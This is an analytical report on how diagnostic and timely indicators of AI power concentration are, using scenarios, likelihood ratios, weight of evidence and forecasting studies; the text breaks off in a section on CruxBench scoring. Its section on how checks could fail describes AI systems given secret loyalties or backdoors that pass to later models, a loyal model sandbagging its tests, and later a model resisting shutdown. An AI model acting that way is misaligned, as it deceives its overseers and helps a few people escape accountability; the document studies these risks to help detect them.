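# How diagnostic and timely are indicators of AI power concentration?

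## What is AI power concentration, and what should its indicators tell apart?

AI power concentration means that AI gives a small group, a firm or a state control over others that existing checks can no longer limit. These checks are elections, courts, regulators, rival firms and states, and rulers' and executives' reliance on many other people to carry out their orders. Some observers cite the fact that a few firms own most of the computing power as evidence that these checks are weakening. Others cite free, downloadable models that trail the best commercial ones by months as evidence that the checks are holding. Each of these is an indicator, meaning an observable fact or trend that someone uses to revise the probability of a scenario.

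Power today is unequal but still fairly spread out. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. The profile also imagines a US company, Apex AI, whose executives win seats on a government council that directs all American AI development. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Nobody has staged a coup and the presidency still exists, but it no longer works as a check.

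Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set a higher bar for the extreme case. AI must enable an actor to acquire power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A group could escape every check on its power long before it met all three conditions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a looser category that combines power centralisation with the unfair distribution of benefits. One comment in it cites the weight of ten companies in the S&P 500 as proof that centralisation has already happened, a reading so broad that it leaves little to forecast.

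Market concentration is narrower than AI power concentration and much easier to measure. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, for an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies generally consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Parts of the AI market are well above that threshold. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), an article by an employee of the AI company Reflection, puts three providers at roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises use through APIs, the interfaces that let a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. Even if the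 three had equal shares, the HHI would be above 2,500.

That number doesn't show whether customers could switch, or whether a court could stop the three providers from abusing their position. A firm with a modest share of sales can also hold a great deal of power if others cannot do without it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to chart the links among about 9,700 organisations, and treats dependence on scarce inputs such as chips, data and model access as itself a source of power. For hardware, Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

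*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that the worst problems arise where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change providers or obtain a review, and it calls for more than "the theoretical presence of another product in the market". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will happen, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. Market shares do not explain either of these things.

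### How the checks could fail

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar try to explain how a few people could use AI to seize a state, and they describe three routes. The AI systems they consider surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and are far beyond anything that existed when they wrote.

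One route to concentrated power is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse orders. If a leader replaces them with AI systems that obey only him, he no longer needs people who might refuse. Forethought imagines a popular president who demands that AI systems throughout the executive branch put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. In this scenario, officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. Demanding loyalty this openly would leave public evidence, including procurement contracts, rules on whose orders a system follows, resignations and court judgments, but a classified military programme would leave less.

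An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. A company executive could order obedient AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until a military bought one of those models. The tampering would happen inside the company, perhaps long before the military ran its tests, and outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company. The public would find out only if an audit succeeded or an insider talked, and a company that has automated its research has few insiders left. However, Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent system without being noticed.

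The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people gain capabilities that everyone else lacks. This can happen between AI projects or within one. Rising training costs, a sudden acceleration at the first project to automate AI research, and government centralisation could reduce the number of leading projects. Outsiders can follow much of that through spending, chip purchases, legislation and release dates. They can see far less of what happens inside a project, where a chief executive might demand unmonitored use of a model that employees get only in restricted form. Forethought noted in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform on tests.

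Most proposed indicators measure concentration between projects, which is only part of the danger. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if one project leads alone, but still serious if several companies are equally capable. The presence of many competitors is therefore only weak evidence against secret loyalties. The sources on these questions also overlap. According to 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people have worked on them. Hadshar contributed to both the 80,000 Hours profile and the Forethought report, and Stead and Hobbs thank her for comments on theirs. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be.

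### Four scenarios

Outsiders can mainly watch who can build or obtain the strongest models. The frontier is the most capable AI models in existence, and the public frontier is the most capable models that outsiders can use. The two may be far apart. In November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources to report alarm inside the two companies. Business Today's summary of that report, *'Stop training new models'*, describes the unreleased models as reportedly far more capable than the public ones.

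An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which also include the training data and code. With the weights alone, people can use and adapt a model but cannot repeat the work that made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

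Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a score and a follower matching it. If a closed model reaches a score in January and an open-weight model matches it in May, the lag is four months, which is close to Mozilla's estimate for open models. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, only an account, which the model's owner can close.

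With these terms it is possible to describe four ways in which things could go.

Under **independent diffusion**, many developers can reach near-frontier capability by their own means. Mozilla's report mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The world would resemble this scenario if groups like that could also come close to the frontier. 80,000 Hours names some developments that would make this more likely, including a shift away from expensive initial training and an acceleration of AI research that stalls, letting laggards catch up.

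**Dependent catch-up** means that followers stay close only while they can learn from the leaders' models or use inputs that the leaders' side controls. For example, a start-up might rent chips from an American cloud company, collect millions of answers from a leading model, and five months later release an open-weight model that matches it on most tests. Users then get a near-frontier model for free, but the start-up's next model depends on the cloud company continuing to rent it chips and the leading model's developer continuing to allow it access.

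In a **closed group**, a few developers stay well ahead of everyone else. The Axios report shows how one might form. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, people at the companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. So far this is only a discussion. If two or three firms did this and nobody else could match the models they withheld, those firms would be a closed group.

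A **single leader** is one project or state that pulls away from all others. Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus is an extreme example. In 2030, the US government puts frontier development and computing power under one authority. Its head gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and no outside organisation can find the backdoors he orders because none has AI as good as his.

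All four describe who holds the capability, which is not quite the same as who holds power. Stead and Hobbs point out that a government could combine AI with its existing security apparatus to repress its citizens, even with models that everyone has. Which scenario is coming true still matters a good deal, because exclusive access is hard to sustain under independent diffusion and easy under a single leader.

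Independent diffusion and dependent catch-up are the hardest pair to tell apart, because they produce the same lag, the same free models and the same low prices for as long as followers can learn from the leaders' models. In an invented example, the leaders gain 12 points a year on a test, and a follower trails them by 4 points, or four months. An independent follower gains 12 points a year by its own efforts. A dependent one gains only 6 that way and gets the other 6 by learning from the leaders' models. If the leaders cut off access, the independent follower is still four months behind a year later. The dependent follower has gained only 6 points in that year, so it trails by 10 points, and its lag has grown from four months to ten.

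The gap might open more slowly, since a follower keeps the answers it has already collected. Outsiders could look for the dependence earlier by examining the training data, but developers of open-weight models rarely publish that data. The leaders also largely decide when to cut followers off.

### The candidate indicators

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that real-time indicators for early warning of rapid capability gains are lacking, and suggests some, such as the share of code or experiments that AI agents complete at the laboratories. That measure and the others that come up most often are these:

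| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Open-weight capability lag | Time until a downloadable model matches a leading model's score |
| Reliance on distillation | How much of a follower's capability comes from the outputs of leaders' models |
| Compute shares | The fraction of AI computing power that each firm or state controls |
| Withheld models | The distance between the frontier and the public frontier |
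| Automation of AI research | The share of AI research and development that AI systems carry out |
| Supply-chain dependence | Who relies on whom for chips, cloud services, models and capital |

There has been one proposal to measure AI power more directly. In a 2025 conference paper, *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues wrote that "we currently lack an aggregate index, or set of indicators" for tracking shifts in power around AI, and outlined what one might contain. The index would measure how far one actor, A, can change what another actor, B, does. The actors would be academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For each pair, the index would combine A's resources (its "bases"), the means by which A uses them, the range of B's behaviour that A can affect, how much A changes the probability of each action, and the costs to both sides. For example,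 a technology company with money and computing power may fund university research, and the funding may slightly or greatly change which topics academics study.

The index has no values yet. Kim and colleagues carried out the conceptual step, the first of ten in a standard handbook for building such measures, and propose to choose the indicators through repeated rounds of expert surveys. Their design also treats the technology sector as a single actor, at least at first, so a world with two leading AI companies could produce much the same reading as a world with fifty. They allow that the sector could be split into several actors. Their caution about reducing power to resources also applies to the table, because compute, models and automated researchers are all bases of power in their sense, and a base gives no control until someone uses it.

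Two questions apply to every indicator in the table: does it distinguish the scenarios, and does it appear in time to act on? Rising training costs, for example, are expected under both a closed group and a single leader, so they do little to distinguish the two. A likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one scenario divided by its probability under another, measures how strongly the observation favors one over the other. Entrenchment, as Stead and Hobbs define it, would be about the clearest possible evidence of power concentration, but nobody could reverse it by the time it appeared.

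## How does a likelihood ratio show what an indicator is worth?

An indicator is useful if seeing it should change how probable the scenarios are, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with priors (probabilities held before seeing the evidence) of 0.3 each for independent diffusion, dependent catch-up and a closed group, and 0.1 for a single leader. Over the next year, open-weight models stay less than four months behind the leading models.

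To use this observation, she has to judge its likelihood, which is how probable such a year would be in each scenario. She chooses 0.8 for independent diffusion, because many developers could keep up by their own efforts, although they might all fail to. She chooses 0.7 for dependent catch-up, because followers keep up unless the leaders cut them off during the year. She chooses only 0.2 for a closed group and 0.1 for a single leader, because both scenarios put the leaders well ahead. The four likelihoods need not add up to 1, because each is the probability of the same observation under a different scenario.

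We can picture 1,000 possible worlds, divided according to her priors. Independent diffusion holds in 300 of them, and the lag stays short in 80% of those, or 240. The same calculation for the other scenarios brings the total to 520 worlds with a short lag. Once she sees that the lag has stayed short, the real world must be one of those 520, and independent diffusion holds in 240 of them, or 46%. That 46% is her posterior, the probability she should assign to independent diffusion after seeing the evidence.

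| Scenario | Prior | Likelihood of a short lag | Worlds with a short lag, of 1,000 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent diffusion | 0.30 | 0.8 | 240 | 0.46 |
| Dependent catch-up | 0.30 | 0.7 | 210 | 0.40 |
| Closed group | 0.30 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.12 |
| Single leader | 0.10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 |

Bayes' rule is the same arithmetic in symbols. For a scenario H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

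where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The last term, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, here 0.52, and nobody can work it out without a complete list of scenarios. To compare only two scenarios, H₁ and H₂, write the rule once for each and divide one line by the other. P(E) appears in both lines, so it cancels:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

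Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds of independent diffusion against a closed group are 0.3 to 0.3, or 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1, which matches the 240 and 60 worlds in the table. Against a single leader, prior odds of 3 and a likelihood ratio of 8 give posterior odds of 24 to 1. Against dependent catch-up, the likelihood ratio is only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The year of short lags therefore counts heavily against a closed group and a single leader, but barely helps to show whether the followers could manage on their own.

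The odds form also works when the forecaster's list of scenarios is incomplete. If she has overlooked a fifth scenario, her posteriors for the other four are all too high, but the odds between any two of them are still right.

### Weight of evidence

Logarithms make it easier to combine many pieces of evidence because they turn multiplying ratios into addition. I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the factor that multiplies the odds, so "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing, who used such factors in 1941 in the work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, named the unit of weight a ban. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so the weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Arbital's online explanation, *Bayes' rule*, uses bits instead, so each ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit.

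The year of short lags favors independent diffusion over a single leader by 9 decibans, over a closed group by 6, and over dependent catch-up by 0.6. Good puts the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive at about one deciban, a factor of roughly 5/4 in the odds. The evidence for independent diffusion over dependent catch-up is below that. It would take 17 such years, each independent of the others, to move the odds between the two from even to 9 to 1.

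Weight of evidence also shows that the evidence against a single leader is stronger than the evidence against a closed group, even though the table shows the probability of a single leader falling by only 8 percentage points and that of a closed group by 18. The fall was smaller for a single leader because it started with a lower probability. Good makes the same complaint about measuring support by the change in probability. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 and going from 3/4 to 1 are both changes of a quarter, but only the second reaches certainty.

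A forecaster can use the same method to rate an indicator before the year begins. If independent diffusion is true, there is an 80% chance of a short lag, which adds 0.58 decibans against dependent catch-up. There is a 20% chance of a longer lag, which subtracts 1.76 decibans because it is slightly more likely under dependent catch-up (30% against 20%). The average gain is 0.11 decibans. The same calculation against a closed group gives 3.6 decibans, about 32 times as much. If she can track only one indicator and mainly wants to know whether followers are dependent, she should track a different one.

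That average, the expected weight for a true hypothesis, is positive unless the experiment is irrelevant to the hypothesis, in which case it is zero. Good credits this theorem to Turing in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*. Individual results can still mislead. When many small independent pieces of evidence add up, their total weight roughly follows a bell curve whose standard deviation, in decibans, is about three times the square root of its average. In Good's example, evidence expected to yield 16 decibans, a factor of 40, will yield less than 4, a factor of about 2.5, one time in six. Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it shows how easily evidence can favor a false hypothesis.

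### Diagnostic between which scenarios?

An indicator is diagnostic if its likelihood ratio is far from 1. Each ratio compares two particular scenarios, so calling the open-weight lag "a good indicator" is incomplete without saying which two. In the example, the lag is good for distinguishing independent diffusion from a single leader but nearly useless for distinguishing independent diffusion from dependent catch-up.

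Turnover at the top of the capability rankings is a real example. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into an Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Such rapid turnover is probably evidence against a single leader, but weaker evidence than it seems. The record tracks models, not developers, so a dominant developer that kept replacing its own best model would also produce short leads. Turnover is hardly evidence against a closed group, because three firms could trade the lead every few months while everyone else fell behind.

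Some dramatic observations don't help separate the scenarios. In the same issue, Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws. The spike is good evidence that AI has become very capable at finding vulnerabilities, but all four scenarios contain very capable AI and differ in who has it. If the spike is about equally likely under all four, every ratio is about 1, every weight is about zero, and the forecaster should leave her probabilities roughly where they were.

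A weak indicator can look strong when the list of scenarios is too short. Suppose the forecaster had started with only two scenarios, "followers keep up" and "leaders pull away". The first combines independent diffusion with dependent catch-up, and its likelihood is the average of theirs, 0.75. The second combines a closed group (0.2) with a single leader (0.1), and its likelihood is 0.175 because the closed group began with three times the probability. The ratio is 4.3, which raises "followers keep up" from 60% to 87%. Nearly half of that 87% belongs to dependent catch-up, in which the leaders can end the catch-up when they choose. She would not see this with only two scenarios, and might reasonably conclude that power is spreading.

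The averages also explain a common kind of disagreement. Good shows that the factor for a combined hypothesis is the average of its parts' factors, weighted by their prior probabilities. Two people could therefore accept all four likelihoods in the table and still disagree about how strongly a short lag favours "followers keep up". The ratio could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8, depending on how they divide their priors within each combined scenario.

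To separate independent diffusion from dependent catch-up, a forecaster needs an observation that is unlikely under only one of them. For example, suppose the leaders block followers from learning from their models, and the lag is still short a year later. If the forecaster gives that short lag a probability of 0.7 under independent diffusion and 0.1 under dependent catch-up, the likelihood ratio is 7. This one observation shifts the odds as much as nearly 15 independent years of short lags with access open.

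### When two reports count as one

The weights of two pieces of evidence add up only if the pieces are independent within each scenario. Two accurate reports can meet this condition even though they tend to agree, because both reflect the truth. They fail it if they would tend to agree even within a single scenario, for example because one copied the other or both used the same data. Good gives a general rule for any two pieces of evidence, which is that the total weight equals the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first.

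Suppose two reports each favour dependent catch-up over independent diffusion by a ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, their combined ratio is 3 × 3 = 9, and even odds become a 90% probability of dependent catch-up. If the second report only repeats the first, a reader of the first already knows what the second will contain, whichever scenario is true. The second report's ratio is then 1, so the combined ratio is still 3 and even odds become 75%. For example, Business Today's summary of Axios's report on unreleased models has a ratio of 1 for someone who has already read the Axios report.

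A second report can add little evidence even if it copies the first only some of the time. Suppose that, without copying, each report reaches a finding with probability 0.6 if dependent catch-up is true and 0.2 if independent diffusion is true, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that the second report has a 50% chance of copying the first. If the first report reaches the finding, the second reaches it with probability 0.8 under dependent catch-up (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.6 under independent diffusion (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so its ratio is only 1.33. The combined ratio is 4, whereas two independent reports would give 9. Copying half the time therefore removes five-sixths of what the second report could have added to the ratio.

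A prior can overlap with the evidence too. Good's example is a juror who counts the accused's being on trial as a sign of guilt, and then hears the evidence that led to the trial. Similarly, a forecaster who gave independent diffusion a 30% prior partly because open-weight models kept pace last year can't use last year's lag to raise it again. Successive years aren't fully independent either. If one excellent open-weight developer kept the lag short this year, it may well do so again next year under any of the scenarios.

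People are most likely to count the same evidence twice when they use capability indexes. An open-weight model might come close to the leaders on Epoch AI's index, a rival index and a new benchmark, and three headlines might follow, even if the results share data. Epoch AI's *Overview* described the index in June 2026 as a combination of 41 benchmarks. The next month, the organisation began tracking 13 more, seven of which also fed into the index. Counting both a strong result on one of those seven and the rise it causes in the index uses some of the same evidence twice. Indexes can also share data in less visible ways. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic built an internal index from Epoch AI's code, using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Most of its benchmarks are Anthropic's own, so the two indexes are only partly independent.

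Checking the lists of components is a sensible start, but the lists change quickly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had ten components in its index. By November, its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* listed nine, and only four of them were newer versions of tests from the April list.

Using separate lists of benchmarks would not make two indexes independent, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

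Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tried to estimate how many separate signals a set of scores contains. Their measure, effective dimensionality, depends on how the differences between models are spread over independent patterns. It is 1 if one pattern accounts for all the differences, and K if K patterns contribute equally. The result was 1.7 for version 2 of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which was launched in 2024 and gives each model six scores. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, but an average of the six counts both in full.

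If each of the six scores favoured one scenario by a ratio of 2, multiplying them as if they were independent would give a combined ratio of 64. With 1.7 independent signals, it would be about 3. The second figure is only a rough guide, because Sha and Zhao present their measure as a screen for redundancy and warn that it isn't a literal count of separate abilities.

Other researchers disagree about the right number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks and 156 models and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90% for five benchmarks, though with only 19 models. It also found almost no correlation between one test of coding and one of hard general knowledge. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites work that found eight factors in 44 benchmarks. Part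 of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which pushes correlations up. A second benchmark may add more information when the models were released within a few months of each other, and those are the models that matter for measuring a short lag.

One practical way to check whether a second result adds information is to see how well the first predicts it. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) predicted a model's score on each of twelve benchmarks from its scores on the other eleven, using a formula fitted to the other models. A benchmark that the others predict well adds little new information. But even a benchmark that they predict poorly can share an error with them. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively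 for benchmarks, which would make those models' lag look too short on many tests at once. Adding more benchmarks would not fix that, but a different kind of evidence might, such as how the models perform in customers' own work.

### Are the numbers too precise?

Numerical likelihoods are easier to check than phrases such as "strong signal", which rest on the same guesses. A forecaster who had only called the short lag "encouraging" might never have noticed that her own beliefs gave a ratio of 1.14 where she most needed a large one. The numbers usually come from expert judgement, which can be poor. Nobody knows whether the likelihood of a short lag under dependent catch-up is 0.7 or 0.6, so reporting the posterior to two decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement.

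She also needs less precision than the table suggests, because only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Halving all four would leave every posterior unchanged. Good makes a related point about trials. The probability of the exact evidence is tiny whether or not the accused is guilty, but a juror may find it easier to judge how many times more probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty than if the accused is innocent.

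The best reply is to vary the likelihoods and see which conclusions still hold. I. J. Good regarded ranges as more fundamental than exact probabilities, and used exact ones mainly for simplicity. Here are wide ranges for the example's likelihoods, with the priors unchanged. Each posterior range covers every combination of likelihoods within those ranges.

| Scenario | Prior | Range of likelihoods | Range of posteriors |
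|---|---|---|---|
| Independent diffusion | 0.30 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Dependent catch-up | 0.30 | 0.5 to 0.85 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Closed group | 0.30 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Single leader | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

A closed group and a single leader become less probable in every case. The ratio between independent diffusion and dependent catch-up now ranges from 0.82 to 1.8, so the forecaster can't tell which of the two the evidence favours. She should report the first result and say that the second comparison is unresolved.

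Adding ranges together makes the total too wide, because summing the lowest values assumes that every guess was wrong in the same direction. Using a bell curve for each weight of evidence avoids this. Good came to prefer bell curves because he found the ends of a range too arbitrary, and he noted that the curves are easy to add. A person can specify a curve by its quartiles, the limits of its middle half. Suppose two independent pieces of evidence each have a middle value of 6 decibans and quartiles at 4 and 8. Adding the limits directly gives 8 to 16, but if the errors in the two guesses are also independent, the combined curve has quartiles at about 9 and 15.

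Neither method helps if the forecaster has misunderstood what the observation measures. In setting the likelihood under a closed group at 0.2, she assumed that the lag is the distance to the best models in existence, but published lags cover only models that outsiders can test. If a closed group kept its strongest models to itself, open-weight models could stay within four months of the public frontier while the real gap grew. With that in mind, she might raise the likelihood to 0.6, well outside her range. A year of short lags would then lower the probability of a closed group only from 30% to 28%.

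## Where do the probabilities come from when the event has never happened?

The forecaster in the short-lag example chose her likelihoods by judgement, with no record of earlier closed groups to check them against.

An analyst could ask experts, who will give a probability for almost anything but may have little basis for it. She could use historical frequencies, but these exist only for events, such as coups, that partly resemble AI power concentration. Or she could build an explicit causal model, which breaks the event into the steps that would lead to it. The model shows which step matters most, but somebody still has to estimate the probability of each one.

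### Expert judgement

Experts have a mixed record even on ordinary political events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes forecasts that experts made in 1988, looking up to five years ahead, on questions such as whether a coup would oust Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. In a four-year series of tournaments, *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11%. But tournament questions soon have answers, and nobody can yet score forecasts about the distant effects of AI.

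The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, has therefore looked for near-term questions whose answers would change people's long-term forecasts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. They studied human extinction caused by AI before 2100, not power concentration. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, named events that might happen by dates such as 2030 or 2050, and said how much each event would change that probability. The events and probabilities form a conditional tree. The institute's staff then turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 precisely worded questions.

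To rank questions like these, researchers use the value of information, which is how much learning the answer is expected to improve a forecast. The calculation starts with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with probability x, entropy in bits is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

It is 1 when x is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. If p is the current probability of the outcome, q the probability that the answer to the question is yes, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of the outcome after a yes and after a no, then

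Value of information = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 10% chance and thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, she will raise her forecast to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. Her uncertainty now is H(0.10) = 0.469 bits. Her average uncertainty after 2030 will be 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405 bits, so learning whether the sign appeared reduces her uncertainty by about 0.064 bits on average, or 14%. Seeing the sign would make her less certain, because 30% is closer to an even chance than 10% is. Checking for it is still useful because it probably won't appear, and its absence would make her more certain.

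A dramatic sign can be less informative on average than a moderate one if it is unlikely to appear. If an event would raise her estimate to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening, asking whether it will happen yields only 0.026 bits on average. A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation would shift her odds, but not how likely she is to make that observation.

Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They gave the probability that each question would resolve yes and the probability of extinction if it did. The probability of extinction after a no can be calculated from these and the forecaster's current probability of extinction, which must equal the average of the probabilities after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer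 is. McCaslin and colleagues then expressed the value of each question as a percentage of the most the forecaster could learn, because someone who already puts extinction at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove.

The forecasters also rated ten popular AI questions, most of them from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). Among questions with later dates, the difference was elevenfold but not statistically significant. Eleven experts who were worried about extinction also rated some of the questions.

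| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money (by 2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (by 2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens nearly feasible (by 2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI race with no single winner (by 2030) | 0.26% | 0.37% |
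| No highly capable AI that is also aligned with human aims (by 2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The nine-times figure probably overstates the interviews' advantage. Most of the interview questions in the comparison were chosen because they had scored well in the quick first round, partly with the same eight forecasters, while the website questions were chosen because they were popular. The scores also depend heavily on individual forecasters. One superforecaster gave the top question for 2030 a 0.5% chance of a yes, but said that a yes would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the question's average score. Without that question, the published scores still favour the interviews by a factor of about seven.

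The underlying probabilities weren't stable either. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up survey the next year, mainly because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates. Since none of the questions in the table has reached its date, nobody knows whether the forecasters would change their minds as they predicted.

The rankings can't be reused unchanged for power concentration. The question about voting, movement and money is closest to the subject, and it ranked first for 2030 in both groups. The question about an AI race with no single winner scored near the bottom because the number of leaders hardly changed anyone's view of extinction. But that question would matter a great deal to someone trying to tell a single leader from a closed group.

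A question's value depends a lot on the outcome being forecast. For example, with the priors and likelihoods from the earlier table, learning whether the open-weight lag stays short for a year removes about 13% of the forecaster's uncertainty over the four scenarios. If she wants to know only whether followers are independent or dependent, and starts from even odds, the same answer removes about 1% of her uncertainty. To get a useful list of indicators, someone would have to repeat the interviews with AI power concentration as the outcome.

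### When experts disagree

A question can also be valuable because it would settle an argument. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, that would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two sides' forecasts barely changed. The median fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

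One of the best questions identified was whether METR, an AI testing organisation then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that a model could operate on its own and resist being shut down. The participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

In the conditional trees study, superforecasters also put more weight on concrete harm, while the worried experts put more on whether anyone could align advanced AI. This fits the starting points each side described in the collaboration. The worried participants reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, so whether people could control very capable AI mattered a good deal to them. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, so it would take visible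 damage to change their minds.

People who disagree about AI power concentration may split in a similar way. Someone who thinks capability leads quickly to control will watch the gap between leaders and followers, while someone who trusts courts and elections may wait until one of them fails. The size of the disagreement also depends on how the outcome is defined. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An indicator can settle a factual dispute, and sometimes a causal one, but not a dispute over what should count as too much power.

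These two studies are not independent evidence about how forecasters think, because all eight superforecasters in the conditional trees study had also taken part in the collaboration.

### Can AI find the questions?

Interviewing experts and writing 75 questions takes a lot of work, so it would help if AI models could do it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed an intermediate question that should have an answer within a particular 30-day window. Another model then looked up the answer and when it became known.

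The score comes from the market price, which serves as an estimate of the outcome's probability. If p is the average price in the 24 hours before the answer and p′ the average in the 24 hours after, the score is

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

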